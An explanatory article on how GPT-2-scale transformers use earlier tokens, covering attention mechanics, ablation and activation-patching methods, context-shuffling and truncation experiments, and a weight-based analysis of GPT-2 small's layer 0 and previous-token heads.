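# How GPT-2-scale language models use earlier tokens, and what ablation studies show

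## How a transformer moves information between tokens, and what an ablation does

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks that pass all the tokens of a text through the same stack of layers in parallel. Attention is the only operation in those layers that moves information between tokens, copying it from earlier tokens to later ones. The other operations process each token separately. For example, the sixtieth word of a page can affect the model's prediction for the hundredth only through attention.

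In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace part of a trained model, run it again on the same text and measure how much its predictions change. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, loosely compare this to knocking out a gene to learn what it does. Ablating parts of the attention mechanism can show which components carry information from earlier text into a prediction, and where that information was stored beforehand. A related kind of experiment trains a new model with restricted attention.

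Much of this work uses GPT-2, a family of transformers that OpenAI released in 2019, or other models with roughly 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone can download GPT-2, and the *GPT-2* model card on Hugging Face, a public model library, lists about 10 million downloads of the smallest version in one month. Models of this kind also need little computing power. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch in about 70 hours each on a single graphics card. Researchers have also mapped many of GPT-2's components, so new experiments can build on earlier results.

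### Inside GPT-2 small

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four GPT-2 models, with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The smallest, GPT-2 small, is the model used in most of the experiments. The paper lists it as having 117 million parameters, which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, 144 in total, and each head separately copies information from earlier tokens. Researchers name a head by its layer and number, both counted from 0, so L5H1 is head 1 in layer 5. The model accepts up to 1,024 tokens at once (its context) and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

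For each token, GPT-2 small computes a vector of 768 numbers, the hidden state, which starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its place in the sequence. Each layer then adds its output to the hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate, since a later layer can read anything an earlier one added unless a layer in between has deleted it. "Position" refers both to a token's place in the sequence and to the column of hidden states computed there. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation describes software that returns the starting vector and one hidden state per layer, which makes 13 vectors for each position, or about 10 million numbers for a full context.

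After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at each position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model predicts the next token at every position. In "The Colosseum is in", it uses the hidden state at "is" to predict "in", and that hidden state is also available to the position after it.

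A layer has two parts. The attention heads run first and mix information across positions. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works at one position, takes the hidden state there and writes its result back to the same place. If $x_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$ when it enters the layer, then

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{head}_h(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i' = y_i + \text{MLP}(y_i),$$

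where $x_i'$ is the hidden state that leaves it. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling that GPT-2 applies to the input of each part.) The other positions appear only inside the heads. Delete the heads, and the prediction at each position can depend on nothing but the current token and its place in the sequence. Elhage and colleagues analyse the bare case of a transformer with no layers at all. The best such a model can do is to learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

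### Queries, keys and values

Each head has its own set of matrices, fixed once training ends. From the hidden state at every position it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. In GPT-2 small these are vectors of 64 numbers, the width of 768 divided among 12 heads. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and converts the results into weights:

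$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})} \quad \text{for } j \le i.$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. Together they form the head's attention pattern at position $i$. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask: a position receives information from itself and from earlier positions, and never from later ones. Without the mask, a model in training could read off the very token it has to predict. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at position $i$:

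$$\text{head}(x_1, \dots, x_i) = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's computation splits cleanly into two parts with different parameters. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies from them. A head that attends to a position because it contains a verb could therefore copy the verb's tense or something else entirely. Several of the ablation methods below depend on this split, because it lets a researcher keep the attention pattern fixed and change only the copied content, or the reverse.

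A head computes its keys and values from hidden states. In layer 0 these hold only the token and its position, but from layer 1 onwards they may also hold whatever earlier heads have written into them. A head in layer 8 that attends to a full stop may therefore be collecting information about the whole sentence before it. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads, which complete repeated patterns using this mechanism. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding token into each position, which allows the induction head to find a position by what preceded it. Information can also reach a position indirectly. In "The Colosseum is in", the last position can receive information about "Colosseum" without attending to it, if a head in an earlier layer has copied that information to "is".

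A large attention weight does not prove that much information moved. The weight multiplies a value vector, and if that vector is close to zero, the product is small whatever the weight. Later layers may also not use what arrives. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) ran GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia and found that, on average, 57 per cent of attention went to the first token. Some heads gave it more than 97 per cent. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at the first position depends only on that token, so these heads cannot have been gathering context there. Vig and Belinkov interpreted the first token as a default target for heads that find nothing relevant elsewhere. They called the weight on it "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis.

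### Two ways to score a prediction

Researchers measure the effect of an ablation by comparing how well the model predicts text before and after it. The most general measure is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and expressed in nats. A probability of 0.5 for the true token gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 37.5 for the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so the loss is about 3.6 nats per word. Small differences in loss are meaningful. An ablation that adds 0.1 nats cuts the probability of the true token by about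 10 per cent (as a geometric average).

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the true token. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) points out that a part of the model that only shifts probability among the wrong answers will count as unimportant by this measure.

The logit difference is a narrower measure, suited to prompts with one right answer and one natural wrong answer. It is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher might subtract the logit of "Rome" from that of "Paris". Because softmax exponentiates logits, the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A logit difference of 2 means that the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome", regardless of the probabilities of the other 50,255 tokens.

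### Removing a head's output

In a simplified example where each vector is a single number, an attention head at one position gives weight 0.7 to an earlier position whose value is 2, and weight 0.3 to another whose value is −1. Its output is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. An ablation can remove this output in several ways.

| Intervention | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | The head runs as trained | 1.1 |
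| Zero ablation | Zero replaces the output | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a dataset replaces it | 0.4, say |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on some other input replaces it | 1.4, say |
| Attention knockout of the first position | The head can no longer attend there, and the remaining weight grows from 0.3 to 1 | −1 |

The choice of replacement can change the conclusion of an ablation study. Zero ablation is the simplest method and needs no data beyond the text being tested. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning as an activation (any number or vector that a model computes). In the example, the head's output is usually near 0.4. Replacing it with zero removes that constant contribution along with whatever was specific to this sentence,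 while replacing it with the mean removes only the sentence-specific part. Resample ablation uses an output that the head really produces, but one that carries information about a different text.

Attention knockout changes the attention pattern but not the values. Before the softmax, researchers set the score between a chosen position and a chosen earlier one to minus infinity, so that the corresponding weight becomes exactly zero and the other weights rescale to sum to 1. Because of this rescaling, the output in the table is −1, whereas deleting the first term of the sum would have left −0.3. Researchers usually apply a knockout to every head over a range of layers, because information blocked in only one layer can cross in the next.

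All of these interventions also affect later layers, because later heads compute their queries, keys and values from the hidden state that the altered head writes to. Olsson and colleagues therefore distinguish a full ablation, which allows these later changes, from a pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs. In the first run, they leave the model intact and record every attention pattern. In the second, they set the head's output to zero but make all heads use the recorded patterns. The ablation can then change what later heads copy, but not how much they attend to each token.

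Extending the small example shows the difference. Suppose the head writes its 1.1 at position A, and a later head divides its attention between A and another position, C. The later head's score for A is twice the number there, or 2.2, and its score for C is 0, so the softmax gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It copies the number at A unchanged and copies 0.5 from C, so its output in the intact model is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.04. Under a full zero ablation, the number at A becomes 0, so both scores are 0, the weights are 0.5 each, and the output is 0.25. Under a pattern-preserving ablation, the number at A also becomes 0, but the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 0.05.

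A pattern-preserving ablation therefore shows no effect for a head that only steers the attention of later heads. The method's advantage is simpler math. Olsson and colleagues note that in a transformer made only of attention layers, freezing the patterns makes every head's action linear, so the ablation amounts to subtracting from the logits all the terms that involve the ablated head. This equivalence does not hold in GPT-2, because its MLPs are not linear. Aoyama and Wilcox tried both versions of the ablation in a study of how well models predict human reading times and got similar results from each.

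### Patching one run into another

Ablation removes everything a component contributed. Activation patching is more selective because it inserts an activation recorded on one input into a run on another, and so tests only for what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a run on the same words in Italian locates where the model represents the language of the text. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, but doesn't reveal the parts that respond to English grammar, because both prompts engage them equally.

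Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set the procedure out as three runs. The clean run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. The corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation overwritten by its saved value from the clean run. They score the result by how much of the clean logit difference (LD) it restores:

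$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Researchers repeat the patched run for every head, or for the hidden state at every layer and position, to map where the decisive information is.

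Patching can run in either direction, and the two directions test different claims. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, takes a shift towards "Paris" to mean that the activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the context of the other prompt. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, called noising or resample ablation, tests whether a component is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour fails without it.

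Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented example to show that noising and denoising can identify different components. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head L0H0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising the head, the embedding of "Peace" or the neuron breaks the completion, so all three are necessary. In the denoising test, only restoring the neuron recovers the completion by itself, because its saved activation already reflects both words. Restoring just the head or just the embedding of "Peace" fails because the other word is still missing.

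Suppose instead that two heads supply the same information and either one is enough. Noising one doesn't change the answer, because the other still works, so neither head is necessary. Denoising either one restores the answer.

Researchers also use "sufficient" for whole circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections thought to carry out one behaviour. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything *outside* it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient for it, though a smaller one might be too.

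### Patching a single path

When a patch changes one head's output, the change spreads to every later component that reads that output. Ordinary patching therefore can't distinguish a head that affects the logits directly from one that affects them through a second head. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change travel along only one connection.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the idea with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total as a transformer layer does. Written out in full, the output is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route through the network: through both layers, through $f_1$ only, through $f_0$ only, and past both. Give each appearance its own label,

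$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0,$$

and it becomes possible to feed a different input to one route while the other three keep the original. Changing only $x_3$ tests the route that runs through both layers. An ordinary patch of $f_0$ would have changed $x_1$ and $x_3$ together.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a way to measure how much the connection from one attention head in GPT-2 small, the sender, to one or more receivers matters. The researcher first records the activations of all heads on an original prompt and an altered one. They then run the model on the original prompt, replacing the sender's output with its output from the altered prompt and holding every other head's output at its original value, while MLPs and layer normalisation recompute as usual. They save the receivers' activations from this run. In a last run on the original prompt, they insert those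 saved activations at the receivers, let everything after them run normally, and measure the change in the logit difference. When the receiver is the final hidden state, the same procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the prediction, excluding any effect through other heads.

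## How much of the earlier text matters: shortened, shuffled and deleted context

Researchers can also remove information from the input text without changing the model. If deleting everything more than 200 tokens back doesn't change the loss, those tokens weren't improving the model's predictions, even if its heads attended to them.

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues trained an LSTM normally on news articles and on Wikipedia, and altered the context only at test time. An LSTM, a kind of network that was common before transformers, reads one word at a time and stores what it retains of the past in a state of fixed size. Cutting the context to the last 150 tokens of news, or the last 250 of Wikipedia, raised perplexity by only about 1 per cent compared with unlimited context. Predicting determiners such as "the" required only the last 10 tokens, while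 predicting infrequent words required more than 200.

Word order mattered over a shorter range. Shuffling the most recent 20 tokens raised the loss much more than shuffling a 20-token block further back, and shuffling everything beyond the last 50 had no effect. Replacing those distant words with random text did raise the loss, so the LSTM still depended on which words appeared there. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that it represented distant text only as a rough topic.

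Khandelwal and colleagues also deleted words by type. Removing the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 per cent, while deleting the same number of words at random raised it by 17 per cent. The LSTM had never seen text without content words, so some of the increase may come from the strangeness of the input and some from the missing information. They acknowledge this, and describe the measured losses in performance as upper bounds that would probably fall if the model were also trained on altered text.

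### Training on the altered text

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a new transformer for each alteration, so a model given only the nouns in the context can learn to use them. If it still predicts worse than a model given the full text, the deleted words contained information that this kind of model can use.

They call this quantity usable information, following a definition by Xu and colleagues from 2020. For a class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, the usable information that a context $X$ provides about the next word $Y$ is

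$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{p_1 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log p_1(Y)] - \inf_{p_2 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log p_2(Y \mid X)].$$

The usable information in a context is the lowest loss that any predictor in a given class can reach without the context, minus the lowest loss that any predictor in the class can reach with it. The class matters because some information is too hard for practical predictors to extract. O'Connor and Andreas give the example of a text that contains a scrambled (hashed) version of a password and later the password itself. In principle the scrambled version almost determines the password, but no practical predictor can recover the password from it, so its usable information is zero.

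To score an alteration $f$, they compare three trained models:

$$\mathcal{A}(f) = \frac{L_f - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with the extra text intact, $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss without it, and $L_f$ is the loss with the altered version. For example, if these losses were 3.00, 3.10 and 3.02 nats, the extra text would lower the loss by 0.10 nats, and altering it would undo 0.02 nats, or 20 per cent, of that reduction.

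O'Connor and Andreas trained all the models from scratch on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words, using GPT-2's architecture. The extra text is a block of 512 tokens, followed by up to 512 tokens of ordinary text. The mid-range condition measures the loss on the first 256 tokens after the block, and the long-range condition on the next 256. In the long-range condition, every prediction has at least 256 intact tokens before it, so we can learn little from the experiment about how models use the current sentence.

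| Change to the block of 512 tokens | Information removed, mid-range | Information removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the block | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences, keeping each one intact | 17% | 14% |
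| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace the block with the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |

Unlike the LSTM, these transformers use the order of distant words, since shuffling all of them removes most of the long-range information. They rely mainly on which words are close together. Putting whole sentences in the wrong order removes little information, and in the mid-range condition so does shuffling words within groups of three, even though that can turn "dog bites man" into "man bites dog". The last row suggests that distant text provides more than the topic, because replacing it with other text from the same document, which usually has the same topic, removes more than half of the information.

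Deleting words did less harm than most of the shuffles. The mid-range models lost 20 per cent of the usable information when only nouns were kept, and 13 per cent when nouns and verbs were kept. Keeping only function words, such as "the" and "of", was much more damaging. The paper's abstract reports a loss of "less than 15%" at both mid and long range for keeping only nouns and for shuffling words within sentences, but the detailed results show larger losses, including 55 per cent for the sentence shuffle at long range.

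In the long-range condition, models that saw only content words predicted slightly better than models that saw everything. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect overfitting. Their full-text model's perplexity was about 11 per cent higher on new text than on its training text, and a shorter context gives a model less to memorise. They then filled the space left by the deleted words with nouns and verbs from even further back. The usable information changed by less than 1 per cent, and at long range it fell.

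The percentages are shares of a small total. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4 per cent, or about 0.04 nats. Shuffling every word removed 84 per cent of that gain, which is between 0.03 and 0.04 nats. The percentages in the two columns are also shares of different totals. Extra text probably helps less when the model already has 256 intact tokens, so a larger percentage in the long-range column needn't mean a larger effect on the loss.

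O'Connor and Andreas also repeated the test-time method with a transformer to see how much the objection to it matters. They trained one model on ordinary text, sometimes blanking out the first 512 tokens so that training included gaps, and then tested it on the altered contexts. Shuffling within or between groups of three words still did little harm. Deleting words now did a lot of harm, although retraining had shown that most of the usable information was still there. The objection therefore applies strongly to deletions and only weakly to local shuffles. However, retraining shows only what a GPT-2-sized model *could* use, and an ordinary one may use less.

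### How the loss falls with distance

A simpler method leaves the text unaltered and averages the loss separately at each position in the context. The hundredth token has ten more tokens before it than the ninetieth, so comparing the losses at these positions can show whether the extra text helps. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains when this comparison is fair. If the texts start at random points, the hundredth token is no harder to predict than the ninetieth when both have the same amount of context. A lower loss at the hundredth must then come from the ten extra tokens furthest back. If the loss is the same at both positions, either those tokens contain nothing useful or the model can't use what they contain.

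Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch and measured how the loss falls as the number of previous tokens grows. On WikiText, the gap between the loss with $n$ previous tokens and the lowest loss possible with unlimited context shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.265}$, so each doubling of the context removes about 17 per cent of the remaining gap. On TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, the gap shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.325}$, and each doubling removes about 20 per cent.

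They trace the point where the curve flattens to the amount of training data. A model can learn to use a token $n$ places back only if the statistical link between tokens that far apart stands out from chance in the training data. On WikiText the link weakens as about $n^{-0.94}$, while the noise in estimating it from $P$ training tokens falls as $P^{-1/2}$. Setting the two equal gives a usable distance, or horizon, of

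$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2 \times 0.94)} \approx P^{0.53},$$

so doubling the horizon takes about 3.7 times as much data. The theory also predicts how fast the overall loss should fall as training data grows, and the measured rates were consistent with the prediction on both datasets.

With the available data, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens. O'Connor and Andreas found a small benefit from text hundreds of tokens back. The horizon is roughly where the steep part of the curve ends, and a further gain of a few hundredths of a nat can be too small to see on a plot.

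Training with a longer context can make a small model worse. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) reports this for a GPT-2 small cut down to six layers and trained on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text. Each amount of training data had a best context length, beyond which validation loss rose, and this length increased with the amount of data.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found a similar pattern in models of 20 million to 750 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens from long books. They varied the training context from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Language-modelling loss was lowest at around 8,192 tokens, and question-answering accuracy was highest at around 2,048. Their explanation is that training does less to make a model store facts in its parameters when the model can look them up in the context. But they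 tested the models on standard benchmark texts with no extra context, so 8,192 is the best training length for those tests and doesn't show that the models used text 8,000 tokens back.

### At which layer distant text comes in

Shortening the input can also show where in the model distant text has an effect. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how models recall facts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers and 2.8 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the largest GPT-2. They suspected that the first 10 to 20 per cent of layers mainly combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and that text from more than about ten tokens back has an effect only in later layers.

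In the last post, "Do Early Layers Specialise in Local Processing?", the Google DeepMind team ran the model on varied text and recorded the hidden state at a token after each layer. They then ran it again with only the last few tokens of the same text and compared the two hidden states at each layer using cosine similarity, after subtracting the average hidden state across tokens. A similarity of 1 means that removing the earlier text did not change the direction of the hidden state vector.

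With five tokens left, similarity was highest in the early layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then roughly levelled off, with a small rise at the last layer. It was below 1 even at the start, and keeping ten tokens didn't usually bring it close to 1. The team calls this pattern a soft specialisation. Cutting the context to the current token alone lowered similarity much more than cutting it to five tokens did, even just after layer 0. This is evidence against another explanation the team considered, that early hidden states barely change because the current token dominates them.

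The effect of shortening the context also depended on the type of token. With ten tokens of context, the hidden states of word fragments after layer 0 were almost the same as with the full text, while those of punctuation marks differed much more. The team guesses that the model has to join a word fragment to its neighbours before it can do much else with it, but can immediately start bringing information from more distant tokens into a comma's hidden state.

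In the comments, a reader disputed that the curves show specialisation by distance. The five-token and ten-token curves fall almost in parallel, which the reader took to mean that the model takes in text from five to ten tokens back in the same layers as text from the last five. The ten-token curve also falls mostly in the early layers, which suggests that text from beyond ten tokens is already entering there. An author replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within one sentence, and that the claim was about early layers attending less to text 100 tokens back. The reader then asked why the post didn't show longer cuts.

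The reader makes a good point. A fall that continues to layer 10 covers about a third of the model, more than the 10 to 20 per cent expected for local work under the hypothesis. The curves still support the weaker claim that nearby tokens account for most of the early hidden state. Testing the stronger claim would require cutting the context at 50 or 100 tokens or, as the reader suggests, measuring how far back the heads in each layer attend.

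### Recency and primacy in the heads

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, measured how attention depends on position in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (about 353 million parameters). They trained both models from scratch on WikiText-103, and also trained GPT-2 small on two larger samples of web text. They then gave the models a list of 500 common tokens in random order, followed by the same list again. For each head, they averaged the attention scores from tokens in the second copy to tokens in the first, according to how far apart the two stood in the list. Random order removes most of the effect of meaning, so these averages mainly reflect position.

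Most heads showed a clear pattern. In the WikiText models, heads in the early layers favoured either recent tokens (recency) or tokens near the start (primacy). Heads in the later layers combined recency with a preference for the tokens just after an earlier occurrence of the current token (contiguity, a term from psychologists' research on human memory). In most of these heads, the contiguity preference faded within two to four tokens. The models trained on web text had similar but more complicated patterns.

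The recency preference seems to contribute little to prediction. Mistry and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small with the position vectors multiplied by factors from 0 to 2. In the heads that showed contiguity, the recency slope was zero without position vectors and nearly twice its normal size when the vectors were doubled. Perplexity stayed between 19.7 and 19.8 in all versions.

To test whether these preferences affect the output, they gave the models a random list of tokens followed by one token from its middle, and recorded the probability of each listed token coming next. The clearest effect was on the token that had followed the repeated one in the list, whose probability rose about tenfold during training.

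Changing the text can't show which heads cause such an effect. Deleting every word except the nouns alters the input to every head, so the results of O'Connor and Andreas would look the same whether one head copies nouns or fifty do. Mistry and colleagues instead ablated the induction heads, about 5 per cent of the total, and the preference for the following token disappeared. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on web text.

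## Reading nearby tokens: the first layer and previous-token heads

Most of the benefit of earlier text comes from nearby tokens, and researchers have worked out which heads in GPT-2 small read them and, in part, how. Layer 0 is the simplest case because no attention has happened yet, so each hidden state is just a token vector plus a position vector. Researchers can calculate from the weights alone how a layer 0 head will score any token at any distance.

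### Splitting a score into content and position

Let $e_i$ be the token vector at position $i$ and $p_i$ the position vector. Layer normalisation divides their sum by its standard deviation, $\sigma_i$, and its other steps are linear, so we can fold them into the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. GPT-2 also adds a learned constant vector $b$ to every query. (It adds one to every key too, but that shifts all of a query's scores equally, so the softmax cancels it.) Before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, the score is

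$$s_{ij} = \left(W_Q \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i} + b\right) \cdot \left(W_K \frac{e_j + p_j}{\sigma_j}\right).$$

Writing $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $u$ for $W_K^\top b$, and multiplying out, gives six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{u^\top e_j + u^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) derives this split and studies the terms separately. The first term compares the current token with an earlier one, and the second compares their positions. The last two depend only on the earlier token and its position. The two mixed terms, $e_i^\top M p_j$ and $p_i^\top M e_j$, had less effect on the attention weights than the others.

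The softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the sum into a product. For a given query, collect every term containing $p_j$ into a position factor $P_{ij}$ and every term containing $e_j$ into a content factor $C_{ij}$. The attention weight is then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}\, C_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i} P_{im}\, C_{im}}.$$

The separation is approximate because $\sigma_j$ depends on both the token and the position, but $\sigma_j$ is nearly constant except at the first position. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rescales the position factors to sum to 1 and calls the result a positional kernel. This kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. If a kernel gives 0.20 to the previous position and 0.02 to a position ten back, the more distant token must have a content factor ten times as large to get equal attention.

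The 12 heads in layer 0 fall into a few groups:

| Heads | Position factor | Content factor |
|---|---|---|
| L0H3, L0H4, L0H7 | Concentrated on about the last five tokens | High for tokens that form a word or name with the current one |
| L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9, L0H10 | Fades over about 50 tokens | Depends only weakly on the current token, though L0H10 also favours copies of it |
| L0H1 | Fades gradually | Very high for copies of the current token |
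| L0H5 | Nearly even over the whole text | Very high for copies of the current token |
| L0H11 | Nearly even over the whole text | Unclear |

### Joining the pieces of a word

GPT-2's tokenizer splits many words into pieces, such as "sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". Early layers are hypothesised to join these pieces into a representation of the whole word, a process called detokenization. To look for it in the weights, Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and ranked all 50,257 tokens by the first term of the score. With "iens" as the current token, the two highest-ranked tokens in L0H7 are " sap" and "Al", the start of "Aliens". The same head pairs " Einstein" with " Albert" and " chloride" with " copper" and " sodium", while L0H4 pairs "tarian" with "Liber".

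They then tested how well each head's ranking predicts which tokens really come before the current one in a large sample of web text. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. L0H7 scored highest, at 0.88. L0H11, L0H6 and L0H0, whose attention spreads over a much longer stretch of text, scored between 0.73 and 0.81, ahead of L0H4 (0.69) and L0H3 (0.63). The test ignores distance, and words that form common pairs probably also tend to occur in the same passages. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a head joins words, unless the head also concentrates on the last few tokens.

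The position terms produce that concentration. In most heads, the term $u^\top p_j$ rises almost linearly with $j$, so later positions score higher. Because the causal mask hides everything after the current token, the latest visible positions are also the nearest. The term $p_i^\top M p_j$ oscillates across the text, with high values near the current position. The softmax of their sum gives nearby tokens more weight.

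When Kamoda and colleagues checked this against real text, L0H7's average attention pattern closely matched the one calculated from position alone, but L0H1's did not. The position terms predict that L0H1 spreads its attention over recent tokens, but it attends mainly to the current token because its content term for identical tokens outweighs the position terms. Both terms can be calculated from the weights, but predicting L0H1's attention requires considering them together. The analysis does not explain how GPT-2 avoids joining words that are already a single token.

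### Averaging the last fifty tokens

The six heads with gradually fading kernels do something much less specific. *Positional kernels of attention heads* calls them contextual attention heads and argues that together they compute a weighted average over the recent text. The difficulty in showing this is the denominator of the softmax, which depends on every earlier token. Let $\pi_j$ be the kernel's weight on position $j$, and treat the content factors as independent draws with variance $v$. The variance of the denominator, measured relative to the total of the position factors, is then

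$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j \pi_j C_j\Big) = v \sum_j \pi_j^2.$$

If a kernel spreads evenly over 50 tokens, the sum of squares is 1/50, and the denominator varies little within a given kind of text. Treating it as constant, the combined output of the six heads is approximately

$$\sum_j \pi_j\, g(t_j),$$

where $g(t)$ is a fixed vector for each token $t$. This is a "bag of tokens". It records which tokens occurred recently, with the older ones fading out, but almost nothing about their order. The post estimates that on ordinary prose the approximation is off by at most about 25 per cent for the worst heads, L0H6 and L0H8.

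This makes it possible to find context-sensitive neurons without searching text for examples. The post calculated how much each token, through these heads, raises or lowers each of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP. About 100 neurons passed a threshold for large contributions, and most of them had top tokens that shared a topic, language or sentiment. For example, British spellings and references raise neuron 704, while American ones lower it. On web text, this neuron activates most strongly on lists of prices in pounds, so some automated methods had labeled it a currency neuron.

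So layer 0 already contains heads suited to both jobs that the Google DeepMind team suggested for early layers, joining word fragments and bringing broader context to other tokens. This evidence comes from weights and a few sample texts. Measuring how much worse GPT-2 would predict without the six heads would take an ablation.

The post also measured how far back the heads in every layer attend, using $1/\sum_j \pi_j^2$, which equals $m$ for a kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens. In GPT-2 small, the second layer consists largely of heads with broad kernels, and short-range heads cluster in the third and fourth, so attention doesn't simply shift from local to distant text with depth. Because hidden states after layer 0 mix content and position, the post estimates the later kernels by averaging keys over about 500 texts and treats them only as a rough guide.

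### How L4H11 finds the previous token

Previous-token heads attend mainly to the token just before the current one and copy information that induction heads depend on. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the previous position gets more attention on average than any other distance. In L4H11, an extreme case, the second most attended distance gets only 1 per cent as much attention as the previous token, compared with about a third in L2H2 and L3H3. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which breaks heads' outputs down into simpler features, also classifies L4H11 as a previous-token head, based on all the features it examined there.

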